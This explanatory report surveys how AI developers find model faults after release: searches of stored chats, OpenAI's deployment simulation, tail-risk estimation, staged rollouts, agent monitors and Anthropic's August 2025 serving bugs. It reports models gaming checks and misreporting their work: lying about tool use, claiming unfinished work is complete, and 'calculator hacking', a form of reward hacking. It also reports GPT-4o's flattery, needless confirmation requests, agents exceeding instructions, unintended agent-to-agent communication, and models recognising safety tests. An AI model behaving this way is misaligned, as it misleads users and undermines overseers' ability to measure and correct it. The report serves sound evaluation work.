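A search can flag the right conversation for the wrong reason. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked ChatGPT to rewrite increasingly desperate messages asking someone for money and a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search found the conversation because the messages sounded distressed. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch, since a scammer who wrote calmly would have left no such signal. The case also involves both a model failure and misuse, and OpenAI may act against a user's account for misuse.

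Failures that please the user are a larger gap. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential in any of their three categories received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief also gave higher ratings. Ratings fell below average only when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgment, often expressing regret. A person whom Claude has convinced of a conspiracy may be grateful, so a search for unhappy users would miss the cases that Anthropic rated most serious. Flattery poses the same problem, since many users liked it in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

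A developer could run both kinds of search, using defined categories to find known harms that users enjoy and mood to find unknown harms that annoy them. The two searches together would still miss a new kind of failure that users like or never notice. Sheahan reports that judges identified some problems that users seemed unaware of, but these were in conversations where the mood had already worsened for some reason.

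Harm that builds up over several conversations is also hard to detect. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone followed Claude's advice and regretted it a week later. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Studying users instead of conversations would help, but it requires linking a person's most private conversations.

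### Searches that look backwards

All three searches examined past conversations, and none of the publications reports how long it took to detect a problem. OpenAI published its counts without the date it first recognized a problem, and Sheahan's examples do not include when each fault began. In Anthropic's feedback data, the sharpest rise came around June 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the judge that rated those conversations, in November, so the published analysis probably ran about five months or more after the rise. Anthropic may have noticed the rise earlier by other means.

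Cost is the only obstacle to a developer running a judge every day. OpenAI has taken a partial step toward this with alerts for individual users. In May 2026 it introduced a feature that lets an adult name a trusted contact. According to tportal, if an automated system detects signs of serious self-harm risk, a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to notify the contact, who is not shown the conversation. A week later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced changes that help the model recognize risk as it gradually emerges.

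The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's alerts for parents by creating more than a dozen accounts and using them to hold conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. It reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT for Teens often alerted parents late or never (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). Alerts arrived only for accounts that had held such conversations for weeks. OpenAI replied that linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert.

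## Deployment simulation: predicting rates before release and checking them after

Searching stored conversations finds faults that users have already encountered. OpenAI has also used these conversations to predict faults in models before release. Its method, deployment simulation, gives an unreleased model the openings of past conversations and counts the bad replies. Williams and colleagues tested it on ChatGPT models, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarizes the work. For behaviors too rare to appear in these simulations, other researchers have tried to extrapolate from small tests.

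### Five steps from old conversations to a forecast

1. Software picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, keeps each conversation up to that message, and discards everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment built to resemble ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developers add any new kinds to their list, then write and freeze instructions for an AI judge to detect each behavior. The share of simulated replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
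5. After release, the same judges rate a sample of the model's live replies under the same instructions, and the developers compare the two rates.

The fifth step can reveal an inaccurate forecast but not an inaccurate judge. If the judge misses half of all lies about tool use in both the simulation and live traffic, the forecast can match the measured live rate even though both are half the true rate.

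The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show how users would respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

Real conversations also help because models often recognize safety tests and may behave differently during them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional tests such as coding benchmarks and exam questions.

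### What OpenAI forecast, and when

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, with the exclusions described earlier. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and most of the others concerned honesty, such as claiming to work in the background.

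The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20, the day before they first looked at the live results. OpenAI could not have used the revised forecasts when it decided to release the model.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One was each behavior's rate in the previous model. The other was based on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these prompts for launch decisions, but they cover only disallowed content.

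### How close the forecasts came

The table gives a selection of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
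| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the three releases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where they never produced a disallowed reply from any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven, a much smaller gap. The simulation's own extremism forecasts relied on very few replies. Its figure for GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000, or two or three replies in a sample of 200,000.

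Across 60 pairs of behavior and release, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some behaviors are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the results. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

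The preregistered comparison scored each forecast by how improbable the observed counts would be if the forecast were right. The simulation did better than assuming unchanged rates for 11 of 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Its large success in predicting lies about tools did not make up for its errors in predicting fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and for only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most to a developer, but a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on behaviors selected because they changed, and nobody knows before release which behaviors will change that much.

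The simulation scored better than the hard prompts for six of nine behaviors (p = 0.047). The researchers do not count this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the results. Before the correction, the simulation had scored better for eight of the nine. The hard prompts were also a weak baseline for predicting exact rates, because the researchers had to convert test scores into live rates by fitting a line to only three earlier models. For nonviolent wrongdoing, this method predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4.

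### Calculator hacking

The method's main success was with a behavior OpenAI calls calculator hacking, although that behavior also had the worst forecast. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers intended.

When the researchers replayed conversations from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the automated audit found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have learned of it before releasing GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. This is good evidence that old conversations can bring out new faults, but weak evidence of the audit's recall. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. It was also fairly common, and they already knew about it when they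 ran the test.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the judges found 35.2, about 21 times as many. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users of the new model start different conversations. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. Any difference between the rate in this replay and the live rate had to come from the environment. They then compared the replay with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations to isolate the effect of the change in conversations.

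The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this but have not yet published forecasts that show how much the fix helps.

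The choice of old conversations has a smaller effect. For the typical behavior, rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, so using only the latest conversations might reduce the prediction error. But OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during deployment, so changes in what users asked may not explain all of the variation.

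Agents are harder to simulate, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and websites. The developer cannot let an untested model act on live systems, since it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given the company's coding agent.

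These responses were more realistic when the simulating model had more sources to consult. A second model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4's simulated misbehavior rates were also close to its real ones. The researchers published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting but no live rates to check them against.

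### How rare a behavior the simulation can find

OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In 200,000 simulated replies, a behavior at that rate would appear once on average, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

The preregistered threshold for new behaviors was higher, at 2.86 in 100,000 responses (about 0.003%), and applied to the audit of GPT-5.4's live traffic. The researchers assumed that this audit would notice any new kind of misalignment that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 responses. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one, or 0.5% for each. A behavior at the threshold rate would appear 20 times on average in a sample of that size, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

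The audit found no new behaviors. If one case were enough to recognize a behavior, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.43 in 100,000. Needing ten cases makes the threshold nearly seven times as high. In the earlier example of 100 million responses a day, a new behavior just below the threshold could occur about 2,900 times a day. The result also assumes that ten cases are always enough, and the only evidence for this is calculator hacking.

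Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to lead to failures, then correcting the estimate for the biased selection. Suppose a classifier could pick out the 0.1% of conversations that account for 90% of such failures. Replaying a million of those would produce 90 failures on average, instead of 0.1. But the classifier would have to scan a billion conversations to find them, and someone would need to know what kind of failure to look for. OpenAI has a related sampling method called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to identify the data most worth evaluating.

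### WildChat as a substitute for private traffic

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can replay WildChat, whose users agreed to the release of their anonymized chats. Williams and colleagues had three models write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the resulting rates of misbehavior with live rates. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, WildChat also correctly predicted which would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

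This accuracy is surprisingly good for conversations from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviors, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the live one.

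The predictions were much worse for six behaviors that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Average errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviors. A few very large errors must account for most of the difference, since so many predictions came within 11-fold. WildChat is also a poor source of agent tasks, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

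Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, which helps a judge decide whether the model knew that a claim was false. Hiding the reasoning from the judge increased the average error for misaligned behaviors from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for alignment tests, the WildChat and Petri rankings almost matched. This match does not show that WildChat prompts can predict live rates at other companies, and only those companies can check whether they do.

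### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to that query shows the behavior. A test that samples one reply per query records only whether the behavior occurred in that reply. Two queries can both produce harmless replies in such a test even if their elicitation probabilities are one in a thousand and one in a billion, and that difference helps predict what will happen at larger scale.

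Sampling a billion replies to measure such a probability would be impractical, so in most of their experiments the researchers chose one specific harmful reply for each topic. They could then calculate its probability without generating it, by multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive word.

They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the top scores often follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

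log S = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The method fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the highest score among n queries, it sets S to 1/n, which gives

ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a,

and converts the score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

For example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries finds that the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in 100 million, and that the single highest is one in a million. A line through these two points has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −27.9. Each tenfold increase in queries then adds about 0.29 to the score:

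| Number of queries | Score | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 10,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.76 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

Sampling one reply to each test query would almost certainly have produced no harmful replies. But among 100,000 queries, the worst would produce a harmful reply about once in 2,400 attempts, so someone who kept resending it would probably get one.

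Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written queries seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so the forecasts that missed must often have missed badly. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler forecast, which assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution, underestimated it 72% of the time.

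These predictions assume that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution, but users may start asking for new things, and attackers adapt to refusals. The experiments also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion live ones would require extrapolating by six. As with a classifier, the developer also has to name the behavior first.

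The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that the method could also help after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among live queries and see a behavior becoming more likely before the first case occurred. Measuring live traffic would also reduce the mismatch between test and live queries.

### Estimating the tail with fewer samples

Testing for only one fixed reply is a serious limitation, because a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different words. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any harmful reply to a query. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activations, then sample replies from it. To correct for how much more often the unsafe version gives each harmful reply, they weight that reply by its probability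 under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 0.2 / 2,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would usually contain no harmful ones. In their tests, Angell and colleagues matched ordinary sampling with one-twentieth to one-tenth as many replies.

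They also found that small changes in wording can have large effects. One rewording raised a model's chance of a harmful reply from 0.02% to 45%. A developer who tests only one phrasing of a request may therefore learn little about the risk from the request in general. The estimates predicted the worst case among queries held back from the test, but the researchers had randomly split rewordings of the same 309 requests between the tested and held-back sets, so the two sets were very similar. The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to closed models.

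*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that estimates how often a model gives extreme replies and needs only the replies themselves. RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% that produce the most extreme replies. It then generates variations on those prompts whose replies are at least as extreme, keeps the top 10% again, and repeats this until enough replies cross a set limit. It multiplies the shares kept at each stage to estimate the rate of replies that cross the limit.

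For Claude Sonnet 4.6, RareTrap estimated that 0.023% of prompts lead to replies of at least 6,000 tokens (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233). This estimate took 3,700 replies, among which ordinary sampling would have found about one case. However, RareTrap builds its prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, so they poorly represent what users type. Using a different model's vocabulary to build the strings could change the estimate by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often a behavior occurs in use.

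RareTrap also requires a behavior that comes in degrees, such as length, to measure which prompts come closer to producing it. Many failures don't come in degrees. As Xun and colleagues note, an agent either tries to break into a website or does not. They compared methods, including the activation adjustments that Angell and colleagues use, for generating realistic examples of rare behaviors when the only feedback is yes or no. No method faithfully reproduced the way the original model misbehaves while using little compute. Prompting and activation adjustments stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Training on real examples eventually did better, but collecting those examples required sampling the original model until it misbehaved, which these methods were meant to avoid.

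## Staged rollout: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

To learn how people will react to a new model, a developer has to give it to some of them, because replaying old conversations cannot show this. In a staged rollout, the developer releases the model to a growing share of users so that it can find faults before everyone has it. Employees usually get the model first, then trusted testers outside the company, then a small random share of users, and finally everyone. Before each expansion, the developer checks how the model is doing and decides whether to continue, wait or go back to the old version. The developer can go back as long as it controls which version answers each request.

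Employees and trusted testers can describe what feels wrong in their own words, but they are few and use the model differently from the public. In an A/B test, the developer gives the new version to a random share of users and compares them with users who still have the old one. Since only chance decides who gets which version, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the model.

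In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, for everyone after trying the update on expert testers and a small group of users. It withdrew the update within days.

### How a flattering model passed its tests

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and it wrote them.

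OpenAI had checked the update in four ways:

- **Offline evaluations** are fixed test sets that cover skills such as math and coding, as well as personality. The results were generally good.
- **Safety evaluations** could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for fabrication and deception, mainly to track progress.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some thought its behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.
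- **An A/B test** compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage patterns. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. The company therefore had only a few experts' impressions to weigh against favorable test results. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

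The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI had used the same kind of evidence in training, where the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the reward probably encouraged flattery, which could then improve the model's ratings in the test. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Sharma and colleagues later found the same weakness in users' ratings of Claude.

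A larger trial would not have helped. If users approved of 70% of the old model's rated replies and 75% of the new model's, more ratings would only have made OpenAI more confident that the update was an improvement. A very small trial could have been enough if OpenAI had measured flattery directly. For example, if the share of overly flattering replies had doubled from 10% to 20%, reading about 200 replies from each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the change. OpenAI has not published the real shares.

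### From release to rollback

OpenAI's second account gives most of the dates. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's community forum, dates the first account to April 29.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The update reached all its intended users |
| April 26–27 | OpenAI monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback; by Sunday it recognized the problem |
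| Late Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the flattery |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | OpenAI published its first account |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI published its second account |

OpenAI recognized the fault about three days after the public release began and had removed the update after about five. People in the A/B test had used the new version earlier, so detection took more than three days from the first flattering reply. OpenAI does not say when that test began.

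The public release took about a day to reach all users, which left little time to learn from the first ones. The two days of monitoring that OpenAI describes came after the release was complete. Changing the system prompt was a quick partial fix, but the full rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside commentary, called OpenAI's initial explanation "paper thin". The second account was much more detailed, and in it OpenAI promised to:

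- treat fabrication, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its A/B tests;
- give more weight to expert testers;
- sometimes add an "alpha" stage, in which volunteers try a model before release and comment on it directly;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

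Under the first of these rules, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update. The rule still relies on judgment, because OpenAI did not say how sycophantic a model would have to be for OpenAI to block its release. It also did not say how long an A/B test should last or how many users it should include.

### What a small release can detect

Sycophancy affected the model's general manner, so even a small group of users would have seen many examples of it. A small release may produce too few cases of a rare behavior to notice. Suppose a developer gives a new model to 1% of users, who receive one million of the 100 million daily responses. In three days, a one-in-a-million behavior will occur about three times. If the developer samples a tenth of the trial's responses and the detector has 50% recall, the expected number of flagged cases is 3 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.15. The chance of flagging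 at least one case is 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14%.

| Share of responses with the behavior | Average occurrences in the trial | Average flags | Chance of at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 15 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.3 | 0.015 | 1.5% |

To have a 95% chance of flagging the one-in-a-million behavior, the developer would have to run the trial for about 60 days.

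A small release can still greatly reduce the harm done before detection. The developer in this example checks 100,000 responses a day. If it released the model to everyone and checked the same number, the first flag would take 20 days on average, as in the trial. But the behavior would occur about 2,000 times in those 20 days, compared with 20 times in the trial.

Many faults also exist in the old model, so the developer needs to know whether the new one has made them more common. If the rate is p₁ in the old version and p₂ in the new one, the number of responses needed from each is approximately

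n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are equal (the significance level). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (the power). Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000 takes about 235,000 responses from each version, and detecting a rise from one to two per million takes about 23.5 million from each.

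The trial produces 235,000 responses in under six hours, but that is enough for the comparison only if a perfect detector checks all of them. If the developer samples a tenth of the responses and the detector has 50% recall, the comparison takes nearly five days. If the detector also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, it takes about 68 days, because false alarms in both groups make the difference between them harder to detect.

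Two other factors increase the number of responses needed. First, a developer that tracks 20 independent behaviors at 5% significance has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Tightening the significance level for each behavior to 0.25% keeps the overall risk near 5% but raises the requirement from 235,000 responses to about 450,000. Second, the formula assumes that responses are independent, but one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If each user contributes 20 responses with a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs 2.9 times as many responses (1 + 19 × 0.1).

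Small changes can also add up across releases. OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates since May 2024. If each update made a fault 15% more common, the fault would be twice as common after five updates. Detecting a single 15% increase from a rate of 10 per 100,000 would take about 7.5 million responses from each version, so tests sized to detect a doubling would probably miss most of these increases. Comparing each update with both the previous version and a fixed early version would help reveal the trend.

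### Slow harms and rare users

A short trial cannot detect effects that take longer to develop, however many people take part. If people take a month to become dependent on a chatbot, or to stop checking its advice, a three-day trial with five million users will show no cases, even though it covers 15 million days of use. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which takes longer to measure.

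Averages can also hide harm to the people most at risk. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week when OpenAI withdrew the update. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the share was the same at the time of the update, a trial with 1% of users would have included about 3,500 such people. If they rated replies as often as everyone else and all switched from approval to disapproval, the overall approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, and a small increase among other users would cancel this out. To detect the change, the developer would have to examine these users' conversations separately, which means first identifying people by signs of mental illness.

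A trial can miss a very small group. If only 50 people make the kind of request that triggers a fault, a random 1% of users has about a 39% chance of including at least one of them.

An A/B test also cannot reveal a harm that both versions cause equally. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that ChatGPT was already reinforcing some people's delusions before the update, and that the update made the problem much worse. A test that measured this harm might have shown the increase, but restoring the old version would not have removed the original problem. Public concern about such cases continued after the rollback. In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) described the sycophancy episode in response to an article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling".

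### Staged access in 2026

In 2026, developers also limited early access to keep models with strong hacking abilities away from attackers. They gave access first to users they trusted, so these groups were not random samples of the public. A security company may find faults in how a model handles code, but it is unlikely to discover that the model encourages lonely people to depend on it.

The US government influenced some of these decisions. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", and OpenAI hoped to release the model more widely if the limited release went well (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over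 security concerns*). Neither article says what would count as going well. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after announcing them, to comply with a government order barring foreign nationals from using them. O'Brien does not report that Anthropic had found a fault. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

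Some models are never released beyond the trusted group. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as the widely available Fable 5.2, but with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. It is available only to organizations that pass Anthropic's checks and to some business customers.

OpenAI has published the most detail about GPT-6 Astra, which it considers able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and OpenAI restricted its use for a period before widening internal access. Automated monitors checked all internal work in which Astra used tools and could alert staff, who could stop the work.

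The public stages were much shorter. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that on September 3 OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organizations in Daybreak, its access program for cybersecurity work. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reports that the company was extending access to Pro and Business customers a day later. Notebookcheck reports that the rollout also reached Plus subscribers that day, though only in the Work and Codex products, not in ordinary chat. The rollout was gradual within each plan, so some customers waited longer.

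One day is far too short to reveal slow harms, but even that delay led subscribers to the expensive Pro plan to complain that they could not use the new model, and Altman apologized, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. OpenAI also gave paying users an extra reset of their usage limits for each day they waited. A developer that wanted a month-long trial would face much stronger pressure from customers.

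OpenAI kept the most sensitive abilities on a slower schedule. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a plan to let a small group of testers do advanced cybersecurity work first, then extend this to more defenders through a version called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI therefore used the stages to control what people could do with Astra as well as who could use it.

### What OpenAI watched, and what it published

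After release, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to outside customers who use Astra with tools. The monitor checks the model's reasoning, its actions and the conversation for signs that an agent is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by deleting or transferring data without permission. It can automatically pause or end a conversation if it detects a serious problem.

Monitoring every conversation helps most when a release is small. In the three-day example, checking all the trial's responses instead of a tenth would raise the chance of flagging a one-in-a-million behavior from 14% to 78%, with the same 50% recall. But the monitor has to be designed to detect the behavior, and the system card does not list flattery among the monitor's targets. OpenAI also does not monitor one programming interface, Chat Completions, where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time.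 For some requests through another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot link the requests into one task or pause that task. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss misaligned behavior or intervene only after harm has occurred.

These controls can stop a conversation, but stopping a rollout requires a different rule. For example, a developer could decide in advance to halt expansion if unauthorized deletions became twice as common as under the old model, or if reviewers confirmed a single severe case. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the system card's account of Astra's safeguards gives such a threshold, a minimum length for any stage, or the number of responses OpenAI needed before moving on, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra passed a demanding test at each stage or moved to the next group on schedule.

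The system card does mention one behavior that OpenAI noticed during internal testing: Astra's agents communicated with other agents working for the same user in the same Codex software. OpenAI was still developing ways to measure unintended communication between agents, and none of its published measurements covered this case. The system card does not include how often the behavior occurred, how long OpenAI took to notice it, or whether it affected the release.

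## Faults users noticed first: degraded Claude answers and ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI recognized GPT-4o's flattery about three days after the update's public release. Three other problems took weeks or months to recognize or explain, although users complained early. The quality of Claude's answers declined on two occasions, and ChatGPT's models mentioned goblins increasingly often. Anthropic and OpenAI later published dated accounts that allow estimates of detection latency. Where an account gives only the date of a fix, the developer must have recognized the fault by then, so that date sets an upper limit on the latency.

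### Three faults in August 2025

In August 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains. The models themselves had not changed.

The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's software started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up these servers for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once, and they gave worse answers to ordinary requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread requests among its servers made the problem much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

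The second began on August 25, on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A configuration error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user writing in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of a reply, or code with an obvious syntax error.

The third fault came from new code for choosing each token. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, but a bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, could make this method drop the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

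| Fault | Models | Began | Fix or rollback | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | September 4 | 30 |
| Nonsensical tokens | Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 25 | August 28 | 3 |
| Nonsensical tokens | Sonnet 4 | August 25 | September 2 | 8 |
| Best token dropped | Haiku 3.5, possibly others | August 25 or 26 | September 4 | 9 or 10 |

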